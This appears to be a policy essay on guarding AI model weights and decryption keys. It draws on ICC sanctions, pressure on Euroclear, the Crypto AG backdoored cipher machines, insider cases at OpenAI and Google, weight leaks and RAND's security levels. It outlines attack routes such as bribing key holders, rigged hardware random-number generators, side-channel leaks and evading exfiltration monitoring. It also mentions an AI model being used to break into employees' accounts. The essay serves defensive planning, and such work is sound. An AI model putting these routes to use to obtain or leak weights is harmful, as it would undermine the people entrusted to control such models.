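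The United States has openly used its own laws to pressure officials of the International Criminal Court. It objects to the court's investigation of American forces in Afghanistan and to the arrest warrants against Israeli leaders, arguing that the court has no right to try citizens of countries that never joined. The court says it can try anyone for crimes committed on a member state's territory.

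| Date | Whom the United States sanctioned |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Bensouda and a senior colleague (the Biden administration lifted these sanctions in April 2021) |
| February 2025 | Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors |
| December 2025 | Two judges |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer |
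| October 2026 | The court itself |

The 13 people on the list since 2025 include nine judges, on a court that has 18. American companies may not do business with them, and foreign banks often drop them too, for fear of losing access to the American financial system. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) lists effects including closed accounts, failed payments and lost digital services. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge living in the Netherlands, has said that companies such as Amazon and PayPal closed his accounts. In 2025 the press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied ever cutting off service to the court.

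The sanctions reach families as well. In April 2024 twelve Republican senators wrote to Khan that, if he sought warrants against Israelis, they would "bar you and your families from the United States". The executive order of February 2025 allows the government to refuse entry to officials' close relatives. An entry ban is much milder than a kidnapping, but the threat works in a similar way, because a judge whose daughter studies in Boston has to consider her when he signs a warrant. He cannot ask the police for help, since nobody has broken the law.

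The officials have mostly continued their work. The warrant against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was still in force at the end of November 2026, and three judges are suing to overturn the sanctions against them, MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports. But outsiders cannot see which cases a prosecutor decided not to open, so the full effect on the court's decisions is unknown.

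On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as a whole. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," according to CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court, vowing to dismantle it "brick by brick"*. Temporary licences let most of the court's routine payments, including salaries, rent and insurance, continue until 7 April 2027, according to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026). Rubio said the delay was meant to let the member states negotiate.

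The court prepared for American sanctions by starting to replace Microsoft software with open-source programs, according to Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026), and by paying staff part of their 2026 salaries in advance, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026). Finding a bank is harder, and diplomats have discussed asking the European Central Bank to handle the court's money. The annual meeting of member states moved from New York to The Hague because American sanctions and visa rules could have kept people away. A medical project for victims is more than a year late because a partner organisation withdrew, the Associated Press reported in La Nación's *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*.

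The stronger pressure now falls on the court's member governments. Seven countries announced their withdrawal within a year, and Chad explicitly cited the United States. On 3 December the Dutch foreign minister urged all members to defend the court and prepare practical measures (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands urges ICC member states to unite against US sanctions*, 2026). Other members want to offer concessions. One diplomat told Reuters of an idea to exempt soldiers on international missions, and others said the rules on sitting heads of state could be "clarified" (*International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) argues that accepting the demands would in effect let the Trump administration choose whom the court can prosecute.

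The court's founding treaty gives it some protection, because an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the members and then ratification. Infokava, citing the news site JusticeInfo, says a vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest, eight months after the licences expire. A quick concession would therefore have to be something less than an amendment, such as an agreed interpretation. The thieves at Bybit and Drift also relied on a change of rules. A custodian's treaty could prevent such quick changes by requiring any change in who may unlock a model, including a reinterpretation, to take as long as an amendment.

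A custodian could be even more exposed to sanctions than the International Criminal Court. If it needed six of its nine key holders to act, a state could sanction four of them and perhaps stop them from acting without corrupting anyone, provided they relied on its banks, airlines or software. Sanctions on the chipmaker or on the company that services the security modules could disable all nine. Only a few countries can do this, above all the United States, and they are also the countries most likely to have a restricted model. The custodian would need suppliers in several blocs, at least a year's money in reserve, and a promise from the host state's central bank to keep its accounts open.

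### Euroclear and the frozen Russian assets

Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels, holds securities for banks and governments around the world. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union froze the Russian state's assets, about €200 billion of which were at Euroclear. Russia wants the money back, Ukraine wants it spent on its defence, and Euroclear's staff keep the records. Euroclear is the closest parallel to a custodian of AI model keys because it guards something that a state wants released.

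In the second half of 2024 Euroclear decided to hire bodyguards from a French firm for its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, and the other seven members of its board. The Brussels Times' *Euroclear hires bodyguards for management amid Russian security fears* (2025) attributes this to three anonymous sources and reports that the decision was influenced by news of a Russian plot to kill the head of Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer. In December 2024 someone flew a drone near Euroclear's headquarters while Ukraine's president was visiting Belgium, but nobody has confirmed a link to Russia, according to Belga's *Financial firm Euroclear tightens security amid fears of Russian threat*.

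A French banker at a subsidiary that Euroclear had bought took 155 flights to and from Russia between 2015 and 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *French Euroclear worker allegedly made dozens of 'suspect' trips to Russia* (2026). In the summer of 2024 he allegedly invited Urbain to Geneva to discuss the Russian assets with two friends, who were reportedly Russian intelligence officers. She and another manager declined. In December 2025, during European talks on the assets, Rettman reported in EUobserver that a French banker inside Euroclear, apparently the same man, had allegedly threatened Urbain. Euroclear said his trips were personal, and that he held no senior post and had no access to the frozen assets. No court has found that he did anything wrong.

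One colleague said the company had deliberately kept the banker away from the assets because people wondered whether he was a double agent. The American nuclear program allows a formal version of this, a suspension that removes access without accusing anyone. Keeping someone away informally is unfair if the suspicion is mistaken, and the person cannot challenge a decision that nobody has told him about. A custodian that suspended people on suspicion would need a confidential appeal process, or member states would see each suspension as an insult.

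That December, European security officials told The Guardian that Russian military intelligence was behind a wider campaign to intimidate Belgian politicians and financial executives. Bart De Wever, the Belgian prime minister, said Moscow had let him know that if Europe seized the assets, Belgium and he personally would feel the consequences forever. The Kremlin openly warned that it would take legal action against people as well as countries, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Moszkva válasza miatt 16 milliárd euró vagyon veszhet oda* (2025). Russia publicly maintains that the freeze is illegal and that it will respond through the courts.

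Urbain reportedly asked the Belgian police for protection and did not get it, which would explain the private bodyguards. Belgium does protect people who are threatened because of their work. Belga's *National Crisis Center reports uptick in protection files for threatened officials* gives a total of 174, often politicians, judges and prosecutors. An executive of a private company does not fit easily into such a scheme, even if the company is important to the state. A custodian's host agreement should therefore name the posts that receive protection automatically, including the computer administrators, so that frightened employees do not have to persuade the police that they are important enough to protect.

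Euroclear also said in December 2025 that it had strengthened its security and was checking the threat level every day. Mediafax's *Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă* reported that Urbain told the Belgian newspaper Le Soir in November 2026 that the company had not suffered a cyberattack. Her statement presumably covers only attacks the company had noticed.

The legal pressure is easier to document. On 12 December 2025 Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for 18.2 trillion roubles, roughly the value of its frozen assets. The court heard the case in private at the central bank's request (Апрелефф (2026), in *Россия не исключает разбирательств против Euroclear, заявил посол*). It ruled for the central bank in May 2026, and Euroclear lost its appeals in July and October. According to Vedomosti's *Euroclear предупредил об угрозе оттока инвестиций из Европы из-за активов РФ* (2026),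 the central bank asked a Brussels court in November to seize documents at Euroclear's headquarters because it suspected the company of colluding with EU institutions. A government that can't corrupt a custodian's staff may try to obtain the custodian's internal papers through the host state's courts. Immunity for archives, which international organisations normally have and private companies do not, would block this.

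So far Euroclear can afford the pressure from Russia. *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Russian measures had cost Euroclear about €260 million that year in direct costs and lost business, about 7% of the €3.6 billion the frozen assets had earned. A custodian of AI keys would earn nothing from the keys, so its members would have to promise in advance to pay its legal bills.

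Nobody can show that intimidation changed any decision. In December 2025 the EU decided to borrow money for Ukraine, as Belgium had wanted, instead of using the Russian assets. But Belgium and Euroclear had strong financial reasons to object to using them. Urbain has said that transferring the assets without the debt Euroclear owes against them would bankrupt the company, and that Europe could lose the trust of other investors. Someone who gives in to a threat can nearly always find a respectable argument for the same decision, so investigators may not be able to detect coercion from a custodian's reasons.

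Euroclear's employees could not have returned the money to Russia by themselves, because European law imposes the freeze. But until December 2025, the freeze expired every six months unless all 27 member states renewed it. Any one government could have released about €200 billion by refusing, and Hungary and Slovakia were both critical of the sanctions. If Russia had an independent 1% chance of persuading or frightening each government into refusing, the chance that at least one would refuse was about 24% at each renewal. The EU then used emergency powers to make the freeze indefinite. Ending it now takes a qualified majority of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population.

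The earlier rule made unanimity dangerous because the assets would have been released unless every member agreed to keep holding them. Aarne and Petrie's rules for AI chips also expire, but the chips then lock. If a treaty keeps a model encrypted only for a fixed period and extensions require unanimity, a state that wants the model only has to prevent one member from voting for an extension. It does not need to coerce or bribe a key holder.

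## Crypto AG: a trusted neutral supplier owned by two intelligence services

From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The company sold many customers machines whose codes its owners could break. More than 120 governments used its products between the 1950s and the 2010s, partly because Switzerland was neutral. Unlike Euroclear's managers, who knew which government wanted something from them, Crypto AG's customers did not know that anyone was working against them.

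### The owners

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish inventor, founded Crypto AG and cooperated with American intelligence from the 1950s. In 1970 BND and CIA officials signed a secret agreement in Munich, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020), and the two services ran the company together from then on. At the operation's peak, its machines accounted for at least 40% of the NSA's machine-derived decryptions and about 90% of the BND's diplomatic reporting.

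Crypto AG's customers were countries that had not developed their own cipher equipment, and many members of a treaty on AI models would be in the same position. The Soviet Union and China relied on their own ciphers, according to The Diplomat's *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals About the Nature of US Overseas Espionage* (2020). The BND left at the end of 1993 because it feared exposure. The CIA stayed until 2018, when it sold the company's assets, The Daily Beast reported.

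The story became public in February 2020, when the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television reported on a leaked CIA history of the operation. That November, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel) published its findings in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). The delegation had no doubt that the history was genuine, though it found mistakes in what the history said about Switzerland. According to KACU, ZDF had also obtained a similar German account. The two accounts are not fully independent, because BND representatives had contributed to the CIA's version.

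### A weakness that users could not see

Crypto AG sold both strong and weak machines. American intelligence designed the weak ciphers, according to press reports that GPDel quotes. The altered ciphers cut some decryption work from months to seconds, but they did not reveal the keys, and the NSA still had to intercept the messages.

Suppose a hypothetical machine has 2⁸⁰ possible keys. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would need about 38 million years to try them all. If a hidden regularity in the cipher means the computer has to try only 2⁴⁰ keys, it needs about 18 minutes. The customer would notice nothing, because messages would still look scrambled and the recipient could still read them.

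Experts can miss such a flaw too. In 1979 Swiss army signals specialists recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. They got one from a neighbouring country in 1982. A year later they concluded that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although its circuits did not match the manual. In 2020 the Swiss government's cybersecurity delegate advised against testing the successor companies' machines before export, because the tests would take a lot of time and probably settle nothing.

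A custodian would probably use a public cipher that researchers have studied for years, so a secretly weakened cipher is less likely. A flaw would be easier to hide in the hardware security module that generates the key. If the module's supposedly random numbers followed a pattern known to its maker, the maker could work out the key without any of the shares. The cameras at the root-key ceremonies record who touches a module, but they cannot show whether its numbers are predictable.

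### Employees who noticed, and one who went to prison

Only some of the company's top managers knew who owned it, and they decided which directors to tell. Most of the engineers and salespeople believed they worked for an ordinary Swiss company. This kept the secret to a few people, but it also meant that capable engineers kept trying to fix the machines.

According to the Washington Post, the company fired the engineer Peter Frutiger in 1977. He had apparently repaired the weakness in Syria's machines, and the NSA had complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. GPDel recounts that a former head of research and development, who seems to have been Frutiger, went to the Swiss federal police that year through army contacts. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and had ordered the weaknesses. His account was correct, but the police never confirmed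 it.

The Post also reported that when Crypto AG hired another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, in 1978, the NSA worried that she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She later designed a cipher that was too strong for the NSA, and about 50 machines containing it left the production line before managers intervened. The owners recruited a Swedish mathematics professor, Kjell-Ove Widman, as scientific adviser, and his reputation helped quiet engineers who objected to the designs.

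These engineers were a security risk to the owners because they were honest and good at their jobs. Checking the staff for links to intelligence services, as Aarne and Petrie propose for chip factories, would have cleared nearly all of them, because the compromise came from the owners and a few managers. A custodian's inspectors would learn more by privately asking a supplier's engineers which design changes the managers had rejected and why.

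Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, in 1992, accused him of spying and held him for nine months. According to the Post, he knew nothing of the operation. He therefore could not have revealed it under interrogation, but his ignorance did not protect him. The Post reported that the company paid $1 million for his release and that the BND secretly supplied the money. He came home in January 1993, and the company ended his employment that spring. A state that suspected a custodian's equipment might likewise arrest the technician who came to service it.

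### What the Swiss authorities knew

After Bühler spoke to the press, the federal police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company in 1994. Only two could describe alleged tampering, and the others had heard rumours. The police traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but closed the inquiry in May 1995 without learning who owned the company. Two years later, at the company's request, they sent it a letter summarising the inconclusive result, which the company could presumably show to worried customers.

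Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had already learned in the autumn of 1993 who really owned Crypto AG, yet it told the police that it had no sign of foreign intelligence behind the company. GPDel concluded that the service had put its own spying and its relations with the Americans ahead of a criminal investigation, a decision that belonged to politicians.

| Date | Who learned something | What they learned |
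|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Federal police | The former research head's accusation, which they could not prove |
| Autumn 1993 | The head of foreign intelligence and one or two colleagues | Who owned the company, and that it exported weak machines |
| 2010 | Director of the newly merged intelligence service | That weak machines existed, with some hints about the Americans |
| 2017 | The same director | How Switzerland was able to break the machines; he refused to accept a written note |
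| August 2019 | The defence minister | That the company had worked with foreign services |
| November 2019 | The whole government and GPDel | The outline of the operation |

By the early 2000s the Swiss service was receiving technical details of the weak ciphers with American consent, so it could read other countries' messages too. A member of the delegation told Swissinfo that this access had helped Switzerland when Libya held Swiss hostages. GPDel therefore held the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto AG did.

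Accounts differ on whether any politician knew earlier. According to the CIA history, in 1994 Crypto AG's managers told Georg Stucky, a member of parliament on its board, who owned the company, and he told the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger. Stucky denies he knew. Villiger recalled discussing the company with him but not hearing about its owners, and the delegation could not settle the matter.

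The government suspended the successor companies' general export licences in December 2019, and its economic affairs office filed a criminal complaint in February 2020. Police seized nearly 400 devices. GPDel considered the complaint an attempt to pass a political problem to the courts. Prosecutors later closed the case. They accepted that Crypto AG had exported weak machines and that foreign services could read the messages, but judged that Switzerland's part in the cooperation had a sufficient legal basis from 2002.

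The Swiss government's reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (Bundesrat, 2021), states that hardly any foreign governments reacted and that the affair had not damaged Switzerland's credibility. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that its credibility was undamaged. A government that decided to buy its cipher machines elsewhere has no reason to announce it, and one that complained would be admitting that others had read its messages.

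### What a compromised supplier does to a threshold

Vetting, family protection and a high threshold protect a key only if an attacker has to go through the key holders. If the maker of their modules can read the shares or knows how the key was generated, an attacker can get the key through the maker instead. Nine governments could each appoint an incorruptible key holder and still be exposed to this risk if they all bought their modules from one respected company in a neutral country.

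Buying from several companies reduces this risk by an amount that depends on how the custodian divides the orders. The table below assumes that each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being controlled by an intelligence service, which can then read or disable every share in that supplier's modules. Opening the model takes six of the nine shares, so disabling four blocks it.

| Suppliers | Modules from each | Chance of opening | Chance of blocking |
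|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5 and 4 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 3 each | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 1 each | 1.2 in a million | 6.4 in 10,000 |

With two suppliers, a thief needs both, but either one alone can block the model. With three, a single corrupt supplier can do neither.

The Swiss experience gives reason to doubt that suppliers are independent. A second Swiss firm, Omnisec, sold insecure machines to Swiss federal agencies, including the intelligence services, and to the bank UBS. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG*, a 2020 article on the blog Electrospaces, cites Swiss television as its source for the company's name.

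In 2007 the Swiss defence department told the parliamentary delegation that many manufacturers built weaknesses into machines for certain customers, and that the United States and some of its allies were behind this. A customer who switched suppliers out of distrust might still have been spied on by the same countries.

The host state is also a weak point. Dutch intelligence protected the chemical weapons inspectors and the International Criminal Court from Russian officers, but Swiss intelligence joined in exploiting Crypto AG's customers. According to GPDel, Swiss law in 2020 still allowed the country's intelligence service and a foreign one to jointly use a Swiss company to gather information about other countries. A custodian's treaty with its host should forbid this, but a government's promise would not be enough, because the officials who knew about Crypto AG hid the operation from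 successive defence ministers for almost 26 years.

### Open designs and joint inspection

Crypto AG apparently never sold a weak machine to the Swiss authorities. GPDel attributes this partly to the authorities' ability to examine the machines and influence their design. It recommended that the government buy encryption only from domestic suppliers and keep its own cryptographers. An international body has no domestic suppliers, so it could not follow the first recommendation, which also would not have excluded Omnisec, another Swiss company.

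Aarne and Petrie prefer designs that anyone can study. They name three open projects: OpenTitan and Caliptra, which design security hardware, and seL4, the core of an operating system. Published designs can still contain subtle flaws, and Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards, DES and the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The evidence is much stronger for Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers later found that the NSA's changes to DES's internal tables had made it more resistant to one kind of attack, though its key was short.

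They therefore suggest that rival states design the hardware together from the start and justify every choice to one another, including any odd constant or unnecessary circuit. This would take time, so an international body would probably begin with an interim standard based on existing products. Aarne and Petrie think the tamper-proof enclosure may most need a new joint design, because engineers cannot prove mathematically that a casing will resist every drill or chemical. Existing software and chip designs are easier to check, so states could probably adapt those.

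Even if the design is sound, the factory may build something else. The random testing and random assignment that Aarne and Petrie propose for AI chips would help here too, especially if inspectors from several states took the sampled modules apart.

Inspectors may also find a flaw and keep quiet. Checking a cipher machine takes the same skills as breaking one, as GPDel points out. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG*, Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France shared the details of Crypto AG's weak ciphers in a secret alliance called Maximator. Including the United States and Switzerland, the intelligence services of at least seven countries knew, and none of them warned the customers. These countries were all on friendly terms and benefited from the secret, so an inspection team needs members whose governments would gain by exposing a flaw.

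### Overlapping parts from rival states

For states that trust one another too little to design anything together, Aarne and Petrie suggest a device that passes every instruction through two security processors, one designed and made by each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so a hidden flaw in one processor would be useless unless the other had the same flaw. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs would not collude.

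The arrangement works best with two blocs, and each further bloc adds another processor. Aarne and Petrie give an illustrative rise in security costs from 5% to 10% of a chip's price, which a custodian with a handful of modules could easily afford. The part that compares the outputs also needs protection, perhaps inside nested enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

Comparing outputs would not work for generating a key, because two properly working random-number generators will almost always give different results. The custodian could instead combine their numbers. Suppose each device generates a digit, and the custodian adds the two and keeps the last digit of the sum. If one maker has rigged its device to produce 4 every time, the result is still equally likely to be any digit, provided the other device's digit is random. Each device must commit to its number before it receives the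 other's, or a rigged device could control the result.

A doctored processor could also leak the key while giving all the right outputs, for example through small changes in its power use. Each bloc's processor could hold only part of the key, so that neither maker could learn the whole key from such a leak.

Requiring processors from both blocs makes the device easier to block. If each bloc's processor has an independent 5% chance of containing a deliberate fault, the chance that both do is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. Either bloc could lock the device at any time and blame a malfunction. The custodian would need spare modules from both blocs and a replacement rule that prevented either bloc from installing its own module alone.

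Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the protective casing for the other's chips, which would give each a strong reason to make a casing that its rival could not open. This suits a rule that stops a state from tampering with its own AI chips, but it suits key shares less well, because the maker of the casing might want the share inside. The custodian would have to keep the maker's engineers away from the device after delivery and find someone else to repair it.

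## AI companies as today's holders of the weights

The companies that trained the most capable AI models hold the weights, as no treaty body is in charge of them. These companies employ thousands of people from many countries, and foreign governments have good reason to want the weights. Two engineers, one from OpenAI and one from Google, have been in court in San Francisco this year, though neither is accused of taking weights.

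### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of the television. The company fired Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, and federal agents arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

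The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder. Footage from elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room, which he was not authorized to use, nearly a dozen times in September. OpenAI then added a camera, which the FBI says filmed him going in and checking behind the television. Staff also opened an unattended bag in another room and found a similar device beside Alfozan's wallet and identification.

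He had allegedly used a workplace search tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. A new employee might ask any of these questions. The Indian Express reports that he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were visiting Saudi Arabia and which were likely to meet its ministers. A custodian that logged only access to its keys would have no record of searches like these.

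OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This does not rule out that he learned other information, since executives also discuss staff, security and plans. A recording of a custodian's meetings could reveal which key holder was in debt and when the next session would take place.

The government's account of his motive has weakened since October. Prosecutors first stressed his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and his wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for. Prosecutors said he might have wanted to help a foreign government, enrich himself,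 or both. Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October.

Alfozan's lawyers replied that the alleged conduct was out of character, that he was charged only under a recording law, and that he had an interview for American citizenship in November. In mid-November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign state. On 24 November Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now."

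At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. An engineer may have such material for ordinary reasons. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

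### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he moved more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account. Prosecutors said that, to avoid detection, he first pasted the text into a notes application on his Apple computer and converted the notes to PDFs (ABC News, *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*).

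The files described chips, data centres and the software for training large models. They would help someone build a system like Google's, but they did not contain a finished model.

During the same period a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. While he was there promoting it, he had an intern scan his Google badge so he would appear to be at work. Google did not question him about uploads until December 2023, about 19 months after the copying began. He told the investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned, and Google learned that he had pitched his company to investors at a conference in China.

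A false badge record is easy to catch if someone compares it with travel records, camera footage or the computer's location. Google had most of this information, but apparently nobody compared it until there was a suspect. A custodian with nine key holders could make these comparisons every day, though the key holders would lose some privacy.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer had argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. In August Judge Vince Chhabria let the trade-secret counts stand but threw out the espionage counts, finding that prosecutors had not shown that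 Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria called Ding's theft "systematic" and "brazen" and sentenced him to a year less a day, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The sentence also includes two years of supervision and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

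The heaviest charges therefore failed over whom the theft was meant to benefit. A thief may not know whom he is stealing for, and a government that wants an AI model can approach him through a start-up or an investor. A treaty could require the host state to punish unauthorised copying of weights or key shares severely, whoever benefits.

### What companies tell their staff

OpenAI has told employees a story about a spy who kept turning up at a San Francisco playground with a child, tried to befriend a colleague and asked about work. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, carried by Mint, OpenAI's training also covers people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce employees. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

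OpenAI also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners or kitchen staff are compromised.

This advice suits people approached by strangers, like the contributors at Drift. It would have done little about the two men in court. A start-up had offered Ding an executive post, which is a normal way to change jobs in technology, and the Saudi royal who allegedly wrote to Alfozan was also offering work. A company can't treat every job offer as attempted espionage when its own recruiters make them too, but a custodian could require key holders to disclose any offer made during their term and for some time after it.

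Some employees have worked for a foreign government while doing their ordinary jobs. In 2022 a jury found former Twitter employee Ahmad Abouammo guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. He had passed on private information about the kingdom's critics for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he received 42 months in prison. American prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of similar conduct, but he left the country before they could charge him.

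### How the companies guard the weights

OpenAI says it keeps its weights out of its monorepo, the single store that holds most of its code. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, according to The Indian Express. The store's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI says it restricts access to its most sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

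The same report describes several break-ins. In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal chat and took details about GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, shared a memo with board members titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's monorepo. In late October a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's systems and read chat channels where staff discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records.

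OpenAI and Anthropic use some of the safeguards found at banks and missile bases. In 2024 OpenAI said that more than one person had to approve access to the storage that held its weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to weights and limited how much data could leave its secure systems.

Limits on outgoing data work because model weights are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If no more than ten gigabytes a day can leave without special approval, a thief would need 100 days to send out the whole file. Ding's 500 files would have fit under that cap on the first day. The cap also depends on the rule for changing it, so the engineers who can raise it need as much protection as the people who can read the file.

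About a week before its announcement, Anthropic narrowed the standard it claimed to meet. The revised version did not include protection against "sophisticated insiders", who included employees with access to systems that process the weights. This exclusion was candid and is probably realistic for a company whose researchers need to use the weights every day, but those employees are the ones an intelligence service would most like to recruit.

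In August 2026 the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, has written that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Delays such as two-person approval put a company at a disadvantage against its rivals. A custodian that only stores a model and opens it occasionally could tolerate much slower procedures.

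### Known leaks of weights

No leading company has publicly reported that someone stole the weights of one of its best models, but a theft could have happened without becoming public. A company might not notice that its weights had been copied, because the original file would still be in place, as Walker's key lists were. A company that did discover a theft might not want to announce it.

Weights have leaked from companies several times, mostly after the company had shared them with others or stored them carelessly.

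- In October 2022 an intruder broke into the code storage of NovelAI, a small American company, and its image-generating models were soon circulating online.
- In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted the files publicly.
- In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online under another name. Its chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

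None of the three companies regained control of its model. Meta sent takedown notices, but people had already made copies. The models were far less capable than today's, so the consequences were small.

Two of these leaks came from outside the organisation that owned the model. A treaty that let several states run a restricted model in their own laboratories would create the same risk, and each added site would increase the number of people able to leak it. The custodian would do better to keep the weights in one or two places and let the states send their requests there.

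### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, provides the usual scale for judging such defences. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop. The resources in the table are the report's rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
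|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND identified 38 ways of attacking weights, including bribery, extortion and getting a planted candidate hired. It treated these as realistic methods that a developer should plan for alongside hacking. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee in Nevada $1 million to install malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested the man that August.

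At $1 million each, bribing six of nine key holders would cost $6 million, which is within the budget for a level 4 operation and far below the budget for level 5. For a state, the money is therefore a smaller obstacle than the risk that a holder reports the offer, as the Tesla employee did. If each holder has a 50% chance of reporting an offer, the chance that none of the six reports it is 1 in 64. Threats against families change this calculation because they give holders a reason not to report.

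According to the report, no organisation could yet reach level 5 in 2024, and doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard* is an attempt to work out what that level would require, including isolated networks and caps on outgoing data.

Companies' public claims are hard to place on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers directly to RAND's levels and calls for roughly level 2 for some dangerous capabilities and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic uses its own scale, and it excluded sophisticated insiders, who are part of the threat that RAND assigns to level 3. Hacktron's three researchers were much closer to the attackers RAND assigns to level 2 or 3 than to a state agency, though they reached OpenAI's code and not its weights.

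### Vetting and nationality

In 2024, after OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* for security clearances, regular integrity tests and constant monitoring at AI companies. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, also proposes vetting. The government could vet the engineers who handle weights much as it vets cleared staff.

A company vetting staff on its own can confirm a degree and, with consent, look at credit and criminal records, but it can't search intelligence files. American law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs to screen staff, with exceptions that include some defence and intelligence contractors.

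Trump administration officials have called it a security weakness that AI companies employ Chinese nationals, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Both engineers in the San Francisco cases were foreign nationals, which might seem to support screening by nationality.

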